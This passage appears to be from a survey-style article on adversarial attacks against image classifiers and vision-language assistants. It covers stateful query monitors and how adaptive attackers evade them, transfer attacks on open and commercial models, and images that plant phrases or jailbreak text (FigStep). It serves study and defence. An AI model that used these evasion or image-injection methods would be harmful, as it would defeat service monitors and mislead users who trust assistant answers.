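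A small change to the picture leaves most windows unchanged, so two nearly identical pictures share most of their 50 hashes, while unrelated pictures share almost none. If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, and the service can clear them every day or so.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack before it finished, usually within seven queries. It flagged at least 95% of the queries in four of the attacks, and between 62% and 95% in the Boundary Attack, depending on the collection. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack reached its goal within 100,000 queries. The fastest attack would have taken about three years if the attacker had stopped at each rejection and resumed after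 a daily reset.

Rejecting a query is also a milder penalty than banning the account, because an honest customer whose picture happens to resemble an earlier one loses only one answer.

### Where to set the threshold

In an invented example, a parent uploads five frames from a burst of birthday party photos to a service that stores a fingerprint of 50 hashes for each image. The first frame matches nothing. The other four share 33, 26, 18 and 9 hashes with their closest earlier frame, fewer as the children move about. On the same day, an attacker sends six queries that share 48, 45, 37, 27, 21 and 16 hashes with earlier ones. If the operator flags only images that share more than 33 hashes, the service misses the attacker's last three queries, but a threshold low enough to catch any of those also flags at least one of the parent's photos.

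| The service rejects a query that shares | Attack queries rejected | Burst frames rejected |
|---|---|---|
| more than 40 hashes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| more than 25 hashes | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| more than 15 hashes | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

No threshold classifies every query correctly, because the two ranges overlap. A service that accepts all the party photographs must accept any query sharing up to 33 hashes, so it misses three of the attacker's queries.

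Li, Shan and colleagues measured the trade-off between false alarms and detection on CIFAR-10. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 raised the false-alarm rate from 0.0% to 0.74%, which would mean 7,400 rejected pictures a day on a service with a million honest queries a day. It also raised the share of Boundary Attacks detected from 40% to 95% when the attacks could change each picture four times as much as usual. Detection of HopSkipJumpAttack with the same allowance stayed at 40%.

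Those rates were measured on mostly unrelated photographs, and the defences wrongly flag near-duplicates much more often. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) submitted every frame of 100 videos of people's faces as a separate query. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames. PIHA, a similar defence that compares colour patterns in blocks of the picture, wrongly flagged 23.66%. A service for sorting holiday photographs could hardly use either defence at these settings.

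### A ceiling on detection

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the conflict arises in any defence that turns pictures into features and flags two pictures whose features lie within some threshold distance. The proof assumes that the distance between two pictures' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the pictures themselves.

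The proof has two steps. First, a low false-alarm rate, α, forces the threshold to be small. If M is the average distance between two natural pictures, the threshold can be at most K_U × M / (1 − α). Second, the defence can match a picture with a noisy copy only if the noise is no longer than the threshold divided by K_L. Together these give

detection rate ≤ the probability that the noise is no longer than (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

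Fewer false alarms mean a smaller α and so a lower ceiling on detection. Noisier attack queries lower it too.

The formula gives little information about any particular service, however. K_U / K_L is at least 1, so the ceiling stays near 100% until the attacker's noise is about as long as the average distance between two unrelated photographs. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0% to 1% moves the limit on the noise by only 1%. The theorem establishes the direction of the trade-off for a class of defences, but the size of the trade-off has to be measured.

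Hooda and colleagues measured the trade-off between detection and false alarms for Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million images from each of two collections. For both defences, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the queries got noisier. On ImageNet, both performed poorly once the noise had a standard deviation above about 2.6 out of 255. But noisier queries also gave the attacker less accurate gradient estimates, and following them raised the classifier's error by less.

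In the theorem, a false alarm is a match between one pair of natural pictures, but a service compares each new picture with its whole record. If one pair in a million matched by accident and the service held a million pictures, it would wrongly flag about 63% of new ones, assuming the comparisons were independent. A longer record catches attackers who spread their queries over more time, but it also makes the service more likely to flag honest users' pictures by accident.

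### Judging the whole history

Attackers who adapted their queries got past several such defences. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, they succeeded on average in 77.63% of attempts against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

Query provenance analysis is a defence that examines how queries build up over time. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, to form groups of connected pictures. Each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then checks whether their shape resembles an attack. An attack tends to grow into a large tree, with a cluster of queries around one picture, then a step to another cluster, while honest queries mostly form small, scattered groups.

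The defence adds up the similarities within a group of queries, so it can detect an attack even when no two queries are very alike. Suppose an attacker sends 100 queries, each sharing only 30% of its features with its closest predecessor, while a parent uploads five frames that share 80%. A rule that flags any pair above 50% would catch the parent and miss the attacker. Adding up the similarities gives the attacker's group a score of 29.7 from 99 links, and the parent's group a score of 3.2 from four links. The defence also ignores groups of 15 or fewer pictures, so a short burst never reaches the neural network.

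The adapted versions of six attacks succeeded in 4.08% of attempts on average across four image datasets. The false alarm rate on the face videos fell to 0.23%. The new defence needed about 20 queries to detect an ordinary attack, compared with about five for Blacklight and PIHA, so a very quick attack can finish before it is detected. The adapted Square Attack still succeeded on 20% of CIFAR-10 images, in some cases within ten queries. The new defence also flagged fewer queries than Blacklight did in some ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10.

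The low success rate for adapted attacks calls for some caution because these attacks came from earlier work against defences that judge pairs of queries. They could react to the new defence's rejections, but they were not designed to hide a growing group of linked queries.

### Returning misleading scores

A service can also leave the queries alone and make its answers less useful to an attacker. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters the confidence scores without changing the label. The paper starts from a weakness in an earlier defence of this kind, AAA, which changes the scores so that an attacker who follows them moves the wrong way. Its inventors had revised it to resist attackers who notice this, but Fu and colleagues showed that the revised version could still be beaten. On one ImageNet classifier, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% when the attacker adapted.

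Dashed Line Defense distorts the number that the Square Attack tries to shrink, the correct label's lead over the next-highest label. It divides possible leads into intervals, 6 units long in the main tests. Within each interval it switches between two rules many times. Under one rule, the reported lead falls as the true lead falls, and under the other it rises. For a true lead L between 0 and 6, the two rules are

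reported lead = 1.8 + 0.7 × L, or reported lead = 1.8 − 0.3 × L

Suppose the true lead is 4.4 and the service reports 4.88. The attacker tries a change that reduces the true lead to 4.3, which falls under the second rule, and the service reports 0.51. This looks like a lot of progress, so the attacker keeps the change. The next two attempts reduce the true lead to 3.5 and 3.0, but the service reports 0.75 and 3.9. Both look worse than 0.51, so the attacker discards them and stays at 4.3. Neither rule gives a reported lead of zero or less, so the label stays the same.

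Fu and colleagues tested the defence with the Square Attack on 1,000 photographs that each classifier labelled correctly. The attack could change each pixel value by at most about 13 out of 255 and make at most 2,500 queries per photograph. They tried the standard attack and three adapted versions. The table gives the percentage of photographs still correctly labelled after the most effective of the four.

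| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Random noise added to each query | 53.1 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| AAA, original version | 22.2 | 17.5 | 40.6 |
| AAA, revised version | 36.8 | 41.5 | 56.3 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9 | 66.3 | 81.4 |

The version of the attack that did best against Dashed Line Defense sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, to escape traps like the one at 4.3. It is slow, and even with no defence it only reduced WideResNet-50's accuracy to 58.1%, slightly below the 60.9% with the defence. Most of the defence's benefit therefore comes from denying the attacker a faster method, and the tests don't show what happens when an attacker has far more than 2,500 queries. A record of queries could help enforce a query limit, though Fu and colleagues treat detection from past queries as a separate line of work.

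The defence doesn't change the labels that honest customers receive, but it can make the reported lead wrong by as much as 6 units. This affects anyone who uses the scores, for example to send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer. The defence also does nothing against label-only attacks.

### When some answers cost more than others

Counting queries is a sensible way to measure an attack if every query has the same consequence for the attacker, as when a customer pays a flat fee for each one. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is rarely true of a security filter. A flagged picture may lead to a review or a ban, while one that passes has almost no consequences for the sender.

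Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, put this in a simple formula, where c is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one:

total cost = c × flagged queries + unflagged queries

The social network X, for example, lets an account post up to 2,400 times a day but suspends it after about 5 to 10 posts that break its rules on explicit pictures. Ordinary label-only attacks keep testing both sides of the decision boundary, so the filter flags about half of their queries. With a limit of ten violations, X would suspend the attacker after about 20 posts.

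Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided flagged queries but did not try to limit unflagged ones. Salmani and colleagues estimate that one such attack makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries use up 10 accounts, and the unflagged ones use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit. On this estimate, a flagged query uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged one 1/2,400, so c, the ratio of the two, is 240.

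They therefore adapted existing attacks to work with any value of c, and compared how much the original and adapted versions changed the picture for the same total cost. For HopSkipJumpAttack on one ImageNet classifier, the adapted version's change was 5% smaller when a flagged query cost twice as much as an unflagged one, 14% smaller at five times the cost, 54% smaller at 100 times and 48% smaller at 1,000 times. In the X example c is 240, which is in the range where adapting helps most.

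Flagging queries still protects a service if each flagged query uses much more of the attacker's budget than an unflagged one. When a flagged query counted as 1,000 unflagged queries, the adapted attack had to change the image nearly six times as much as when a flagged query counted as two, even though it had 25 times the total budget. An ordinary attack with half its queries flagged would use up that larger budget in about 500 queries.

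A service that keeps a record of queries can also penalise unflagged ones. A content filter penalises only the pictures it flags, while a monitor like that of Chen and colleagues closes an account for sending too many similar pictures, whatever label they get. If the monitor caught a stealthy attack's million unflagged queries at its fastest rate, one detection per 51 queries, the attacker would lose about 19,600 accounts instead of 400. Disguising the queries would reduce that number. A stricter threshold would raise it again, but would also catch more people who upload bursts of photographs.

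## Open models that relate images and text

An attacker who wants to avoid appearing in a service's query logs can do most of the work offline if a model closely related to the service's is free to download. This is often possible with image-text models because developers have published the weights of many of them, and companies can train a published model further on their own data. These models also accept both images and text, so an attacker may be able to change the words as well as the picture.

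The best known open image-text model is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, and compares their embeddings by cosine similarity. ALBEF, TCL and BLIP add another network that processes the image and the text together. People use such models for matching, which checks whether a caption fits a picture, and for retrieval, which searches a collection for the caption that best fits a picture or the picture that best fits a caption. Labelling a picture by its closest candidate sentence is called zero-shot labelling, because a user can change the list of classes without retraining the model.

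### Two inputs as angles

Suppose embeddings are arrows on a flat sheet, each described by its angle. The true caption of a photograph lies at 0 degrees, the photograph at 10 degrees and a rival caption at 60 degrees. The cosine similarity of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, so the photograph has a similarity of 0.98 to its true caption and 0.64 to the rival. The table shows what happens when an attacker moves the image by 15 degrees, the true caption by 15 degrees, or both.

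| Change | Image | True caption | Similarity to true caption | Similarity to rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10° | 0° | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Image only | 25° | 0° | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Caption only | 10° | −15° | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 25° | −15° | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Both, in the same direction | 25° | 15° | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Changing only the image or only the caption is not enough. The rival caption wins only if the image passes the halfway point between the two captions, which is at 30 degrees before the true caption moves. Moving the true caption to −15 degrees shifts the halfway point to 22.5 degrees, so the image at 25 degrees is past it and the rival wins. Moving the true caption to +15 degrees instead makes the true match as strong as it was before the attack, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the caption unchanged.

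### Coordinating the changes

*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) reports a case in which changes to a picture and a sentence cancelled each other out. The model, ALBEF, had to judge whether the sentence followed from the picture. Changing only the picture switched its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but when the sentence was also changed independently, the attack failed.

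Their method, Co-Attack, first replaces one word of the text, which is harder to adjust finely, with a similar one. It then changes the picture to push its embedding away from both its original position and the embedding of the altered caption. In the example above, the attacker would see that the caption had moved to −15 degrees and push the image towards the positive side.

Zhang and colleagues had full access to the weights and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 2 out of 255. They tested CLIP on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, a collection with about five captions per photograph, and counted a success when the top caption retrieved was wrong. Changing one word succeeded on 19.6% of photographs and changing the picture on 56.2%. Changing both independently raised this to 64.0%, and coordinating the two changes with Co-Attack raised it to 73.8%. The gain from coordination was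 larger under a stricter test that required all of the top ten captions to be wrong, where Co-Attack succeeded on 74.9% of photographs and independent changes on 52.9%.

Coordination helped less with ALBEF. It raised the success rate from 65.7% to 70.6% on Flickr30K but lowered it from 60.5% to 58.8% on another collection, MSCOCO. CLIP ranks captions only by the angle between two embeddings, as in the example, while ALBEF uses an additional network to rerank the best candidates.

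### Moving to a model the attacker doesn't hold

Co-Attack's altered pairs often fail on other models. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traced around half of these failures to photographs having several correct captions. Suppose the photograph in the example has a second correct caption at 20 degrees. The coordinated attack moves the image to 25 degrees, away from the first caption but within 5 degrees of the second, so it now matches a correct caption better than it did at the start.

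Lu and colleagues therefore altered several captions for each picture and pushed the picture away from all of them at once. They also used copies of the picture at several sizes to make the change depend less on details of the surrogate. With Co-Attack, 41% to 51% of the pictures that fooled the surrogate, depending on the target, failed to fool the target because it still matched them to another correct caption. The new attack cut this to 29% to 39%.

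An attack that pushes an image away from its correct captions can fail if it also pushes the image away from the wrong ones. If the image in the example moves to −40 degrees, its similarity falls to 0.77 for the true caption and −0.17 for the rival, so the true caption is still the closer match. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *HQA-VLAttack* that earlier transfer attacks had this side effect. Their attack lowers the image's similarity to correct captions while raising its similarity to wrong ones. It takes substitute words from a list built to keep synonyms close together, because a language model filling the gap in "I … you" may suggest "hate" as readily as "love".

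The attack sends no queries. Liu and colleagues computed changes to images and captions on ALBEF and tried them on other models, again with a limit of 2 out of 255 per pixel value and one changed word per caption. The table gives the percentage of Flickr30K photographs for which the model ranked a wrong caption first.

| Attack computed on ALBEF | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.5 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
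| One word only | 11.6 | 12.6 | 29.3 |
| Both, independently | 65.7 | 17.6 | 31.2 |
| Co-Attack | 77.2 | 15.2 | 23.6 |
| Set-level Guidance Attack | 97.2 | 45.4 | 33.4 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 99.8 | 73.0 | 52.2 |

On the surrogate, the model the attacker holds, changing the picture works much better than changing a word, but it works worse on the other two models. A swapped word probably shifts the meaning a little for any model, while the pixel changes are fitted to one network. Co-Attack did worse on TCL and CLIP than independent changes, so its coordination seems to fit the surrogate too closely. Similarity between models still matters for the newest attack. When Liu and colleagues computed the changes on CLIP instead, only 25.1% of them fooled ALBEF.

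These rates are hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. Liu and colleagues altered the captions in the collection as well as the pictures used to search it, but an outsider who uploads a photograph to a search service usually can't edit the captions the service holds. Studies also measure success differently. Liu and colleagues reported a 93.3% success rate for Co-Attack on CLIP with full access, while Zhang and colleagues reported 73.8% for the same photographs and budget, so the rates are comparable only within one study.

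### Checking guesses with a few queries

Someone who asks a model a question about a picture controls both the picture and the question. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that fine-tunes a public image-text model on private data for a task such as answering questions. The attacker has the public model but can only query the company's version.

The attacker uses the public model to compute a change to the picture that makes its internal representation differ from the original's at every layer, then submits the altered picture. The attacker doesn't need to know the company's task, because the change damages representations that every task depends on. If the answer stays the same, the attacker goes back to the original picture and tries versions of the question with one word replaced by a synonym. If those also fail, the attacker goes through the altered questions,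 starting with those closest in meaning to the original, and adjusts the picture further to suit each one.

Yin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 out of 255, eight times the budget in the retrieval tests. For each test, they used 5,000 examples that the model had answered correctly. The examples came from VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, and NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about photographs is true. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

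| Model and test | Picture only | Question only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 78.1 |
| BLIP, VQAv2 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
| BLIP, NLVR2 | 27.2 | 33.1 | 52.7 |

For BLIP on VQAv2, the full attack's success rate is higher than the image-only and text-only rates added together, so some answers changed only when the attacker altered both inputs.

The study gives no query counts, but we can estimate them from its procedure. The picture takes one query, each altered question takes one, and the combined stage takes at most 40. Questions in VQAv2 average about six words. If the attacker tries ten substitutes per word, the size of the word list that Zhang and colleagues used, the total is about 100 queries. Most of these repeat one picture with slightly different questions. A monitor that compares pictures would detect this, but it would also flag an honest customer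 who asks several questions about one photograph.

An attack can change a model's answer without making it wrong. Yin and colleagues had paid online workers rate 650 answers that ViLT gave after the attack, with three workers rating each answer. The workers judged 287 (44%) definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct. The automatic count of changed answers for the same model and questions was 78.1%. Some of the gap may come from answers that changed only in wording, such as from "sofa" to "couch".

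*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, by Fang, Fang and Wang, presents a more recent joint attack as needing only queries. The attack searches for one change to pictures and one to prompts that work on many inputs. On LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, it scored 0.883 overall, against 0.833 for the better of two alternatives. However, it changes the prompt by shifting its embedding, which someone typing words into a service can't do. It also uses the probability that the model gives to the target text, although the study assumes the attacker can't see confidences. The results therefore show little about what an outsider could do by querying.

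### Patches, pixels and written words

Models such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA answer in sentences, which helps an attacker who can't see the model's scores. The attacker can measure how similar two answers are in meaning and use that as a score, whereas a label only changes or doesn't. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the embeddings of the answers.

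The attack divides the picture into 49 rectangles and blanks out each in turn to see which one changes the answer most. It fills that rectangle with noise, submits many random variations, and moves the noise towards those that bring the answer closer to the one the attacker wants. If this isn't enough, it goes on to the next most sensitive rectangle, up to a total of four, or about 8% of the picture. Blanking out the rectangles without optimising the noise left answers almost unchanged, with a similarity of over 0.9 to the originals, so the attack doesn't work simply by hiding part of the picture.

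Ai and colleagues report 81% success with 150 queries, compared with 69% with 300 queries for noise spread over the whole picture. These query counts don't match the settings they describe, which call for 100 rounds of 200 variations, or 20,000 queries, for a single rectangle. Most of their other results are similarity scores, which are easy to mistake for success rates. In one test where the target answer was "Unknown", the similarity of LLaVA's answers to it rose from 0.385 on unattacked pictures to 0.875 on attacked ones.

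An attacker who sees scores can succeed by changing far fewer pixels. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels by any amount. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines 300 candidate changes to make new ones and keeps the best. It ran for up to 100 rounds, or 30,000 queries per picture. They tested each model on 100 pictures it had labelled correctly, using zero-shot labelling with the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

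On ALIGN, an image-text model like CLIP, a block of 16 pixels produced some wrong label for 99% of pictures and a chosen label for 74%. The block covers less than 0.02% of the picture. Blocks with random positions and colours caused a wrong label for 85% in the same number of tries. CLIP was more vulnerable to scattered pixels, which produced a chosen label for 68% of pictures. This is probably because ALIGN's first layers use small square filters, which the Square Attack exploits, while the version of CLIP tested cuts the image into tiles, and scattered pixels disturb more tiles.

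Two ordinary ImageNet classifiers were harder to fool, giving the attacker's chosen label at most about 45% and 25% of the time. Botocan and colleagues suspect that image-text models are easier to fool because they are more flexible. The ordinary classifiers had trained on exactly these 1,000 classes, though, and labelled about 80% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 54% for ALIGN and 56% for CLIP. The researchers also altered pictures after resizing them for the model, whereas an outsider who uploads a full-size photograph would have to alter pixels in a way that survives the resizing.

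Attacks that use written words need no search. Botocan and colleagues describe earlier studies in which a sticker with a word on it made CLIP label the picture with that word. *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* (2023) credits Noever and Noever (2021) with a similar demonstration using written words, symbols and icons. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and words that appear in a picture often appear in its caption too, so recognizing them helped in training. CLIP can therefore treat a photograph of a mug with a note reading "dog" as a close match for the caption "a photo of a dog". In 2023 Cao and colleagues reported that removing text regions from CLIP's training pictures made it more robust, which fits this explanation.

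People can see such words, so they suit an attacker who only has to get past software. They have also worked against models that write answers. FigStep, published in 2025, put prohibited requests into pictures as text and reported an average success rate of 82.5% across six open models.

### Disturbing an answer and planting one

An attacker may only want a model to describe a picture wrongly, or may want it to recommend a particular website. Studies often report either outcome as "success", but *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured the two separately on the same answers.

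They chose seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they used the weights of two to four open models to compute one image meant to make a model output the phrase whatever the user asked. The image looked nothing like a photograph, so they used a second network, already trained by others, to convert it into noise that changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. They added this noise to seven ordinary pictures. They then asked the same open models 15 harmless questions about each altered picture and compared the answers with those for the unaltered picture, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

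| What happened to the answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the content substantially changed | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the target appeared | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The target appeared word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Disturbed answers were about 88 times as common as answers with any trace of the target, or about 62 times by the language model's stricter count. Traces were most common for a shipping bill and a screenshot of program code. In one of the two near-verbatim cases, a user asked for the text in the code screenshot, and the answer described a web browser and included the address www.example.com. For the shipping bill, with the card-number phrase as the target, one model described a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name, which matched the target's kind of content but not its words.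 Pictures that already contained material similar to the target were the easiest to steer.

This changes how to read the other success rates for these models. The 78.1% that Yin and colleagues report for ViLT is the rate at which the answer changed, and the retrieval rates measure how often any wrong caption ranked first. Neither shows how often an attacker could get a specific answer. The 74% that Botocan and colleagues report for chosen labels is for specific answers, but a zero-shot classifier has to return one of the labels on its list, so the attacker only has to move the chosen label to the top. A model that writes freely could give a vast number of answers other than the attacker's phrase.

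The 0.030% rate applies to only one method, which loses detail because its second network works from the CLIP embedding of the computed image. That embedding seems to carry the general subject better than exact words. Liu and Lao cite Schlarmann and Hein, who had full access to a model and made it write web addresses they chose into its captions by changing pixel values by as little as 1 out of 255. An attacker can therefore plant a phrase under favourable conditions, and a low rate for one attack doesn't mean that others will have low rates too.

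BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs. None of its 2,205 answers changed, although the attackers had used its weights, while nearly every answer from the other three models did. BLIP-2 shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and compresses it into 32 lists of numbers before its language model sees it, which may remove the noise. The second network may also have filtered out whatever would have worked on BLIP-2. Showing BLIP-2 the computed image directly could separate these explanations, but Liu and Lao didn't run that test. BLIP-2 isn't immune to altered pictures in general, since the patches of Ai and colleagues moved its answers to a similarity of about 0.8 or more with the target text.

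## Commercial AI assistants that read images

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok accept pictures from anyone, but their makers keep the weights secret. An outsider can't use these models to compute an adversarial change to a picture directly, as Liu and Lao did with open ones, and estimating the gradient through queries would take thousands of near-identical pictures. A transfer attack avoids both problems by computing the change on open image-text models and then giving the altered picture to the closed model.

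### Aiming one picture at another

In an assistant that reads images, a vision encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the user's question. The language model never receives the pixels, so if a photograph of a dog has nearly the same embeddings as a photograph of a bus, the assistant will respond to the dog photograph as if it showed a bus.

The attacker picks a source, which is the picture people will see, and a target, which is the picture the assistant should describe instead. With several surrogate encoders f₁ to f_k, the attacker searches for the altered picture x that maximises

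cos(f₁(x), f₁(target)) + … + cos(f_k(x), f_k(target))

while keeping every pixel value within ε of the source.

Using several surrogates filters out changes that work on only one of them. In an invented example, an attacker tries two small changes on three surrogates. Darkening a corner changes the similarity to the target by +0.09, −0.02 and +0.01, and adding a faint curve changes it by +0.05, +0.06 and +0.04. An attacker using only the first surrogate would darken the corner, but the curve has the larger total across all three, 0.15 against 0.08. The curve is also more likely to work on the assistant's own encoder, which the attacker can't examine.

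Encoders trained on captioned pictures seem to learn similar features, and the adversarial perturbations contain some of these features. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) started from random pixels and adjusted them towards the embedding of a sentence about a man smoking. The resulting image contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and legible fragments of the sentence.

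The attacker does all the computation on their own machine. The service receives one picture and an ordinary question, so a monitor such as Blacklight, which looks for near-identical pictures, has nothing to match it with. The attacker can also post the picture on a social network or a shop page and wait for someone else to ask an assistant about it.

### One encoder in many models

If the developer has published the encoder, the attacker doesn't have to guess what it is like. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, point out that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba, has the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version. Anyone who can run the small model can therefore compute perturbations for the large one.

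One experiment attacked only the encoders of four open models, using 1,000 random pairs of pictures and a perturbation budget of about 13 out of 255. Attempts to make the description wrong in any way succeeded on at least 93% of pictures for every model. Attempts to make the model describe the target picture succeeded on 41% for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the rate to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL and left it at about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. With this fairly simple method, full access to the encoder was enough to make an answer wrong but often not enough to control what it said.

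Perturbations also transfer between encoders. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on CLIP harmed models such as Qwen-VL. It also found that a more robust encoder makes the model built on it harder to fool, but that perturbations computed on a robust encoder transfer better to other models. A developer who publishes a robust encoder may therefore protect its users while giving attackers a better surrogate. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), training the language model to behave well doesn't remove the weakness, because the model inherits it from the encoder.

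### M-Attack and its successor

M-Attack, published in 2025, improved on earlier transfer attacks by comparing random crops of the source and target images instead of the whole images, which gave details more influence. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom had developed M-Attack, examined why it was still inefficient. They found that successive crops gave nearly unrelated gradients, even where the crops overlapped. Most of the surrogate models divide an image into a fixed grid of tiles, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every tile and therefore the gradient.

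Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops before each step. They proved a limit on the error that remains after averaging K crops:

error ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from one crop, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of different crops. If ρ is 0.1, averaging 5 crops cuts the variance to at most 28% of its original value, and averaging 50 cuts it to at most about 12%. Averaging more crops isn't guaranteed to cut it below 10%, because errors that all the crops share don't cancel. M-Attack-V2 also aims at a few pictures similar to the target, in addition to the target itself, and reuses part of the gradient from earlier steps. A light version took 24 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card, about two seconds more than M-Attack.

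Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on six commercial models, using 100 random pairs of pictures and a budget of 16 out of 255. Each model described the altered picture, and a language model scored how well the description matched the target. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. In a stricter test, the description had to match all the keywords that people had chosen for the target. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

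| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 20 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 16 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 18 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 48 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 47 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 35 | 88 |

Every success rate falls by at least half under the keyword test. In many of the successful attacks, the assistant therefore probably described something related to the target, such as the right kind of scene, but missed part of it. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to hide what a picture shows, but not for one who needs the assistant to make a particular claim.

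Adding two surrogate models of a different kind raised attack success to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate run, reducing the budget from 8 to 4 lowered success from 44% to 13% on Astra and from 51% to 20% on Sol. Grok 4.7 was much more vulnerable, with 57% success at a budget of 4.

### Compression, human eyes and reasoning

JPEG compression weakened the attacks that Panebianco and colleagues tested more than anything else they tried, but M-Attack-V2 remained mostly effective against it. Zhao and colleagues tried cleaning the altered pictures with JPEG compression and with purification on three older models. Purification adds noise to a picture and has an image-generating model remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

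| Cleaning | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 67 | 97 |
| JPEG | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| Light purification | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| Heavy purification | 7 | 6 | 8 |

ECLIPSE, Panebianco and colleagues' method, stops changing a picture as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can push it back. M-Attack-V2 keeps moving the whole embedding towards the target, which leaves more margin. Heavy purification stops M-Attack-V2, but it nearly redraws the picture, and the tests don't measure how well the models answer questions about ordinary photographs purified this heavily. The attacker also didn't know about the purification, and one who did could include it when computing the attack.

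Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and asked which were which. At a perturbation budget of 16, people correctly identified 42% of the altered pictures and 98% of the unaltered ones. When they called a picture altered, they were right about 95% of the time. At a budget of 8, they identified 27% of the altered pictures. The participants were looking for alterations, unlike someone scrolling through a social network.

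A second study showed participants 40 pictures, each altered by one of four attacks, and told them to mark exactly half as altered. They marked 32% of M-Attack-V2's pictures, 30% of M-Attack's, and 84% of those from an older method, AnyAttack. Because the percentages had to average 50, they can be used to rank the methods, but not to measure how often people notice the alterations.

Longer reasoning didn't help much against these attacks. The model reasons from the encoder's output, which the attack has already changed. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pairs against GPT-o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. GPT-o3's reasoning sometimes mentioned something odd in the middle of the picture, and the model inspected it, but its final answer still followed the target. Against GPT-5, the attack's success rates were 100%, 96% and 99% at low, medium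 and high reasoning effort.

### Honest answers about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues studied how adversarial images could harm people who rely on an assistant, a danger they call "AI authority laundering". The assistant follows its rules and answers honestly, but it perceives the image differently from people, so its answer is false. People then give the false answer the same trust they place in the assistant. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the request looks harmless to the model.

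The researchers plan each attack by imagining an attacker who can make the model see any picture. Even this attacker can't make an assistant with access to the news name a living billionaire when asked "who died today?". But the attacker can post a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, with an image altered so that the assistant sees a portrait of a particular one, and ask "who is it?". The assistant correctly names the person in the portrait, and readers think that person is the one who died.

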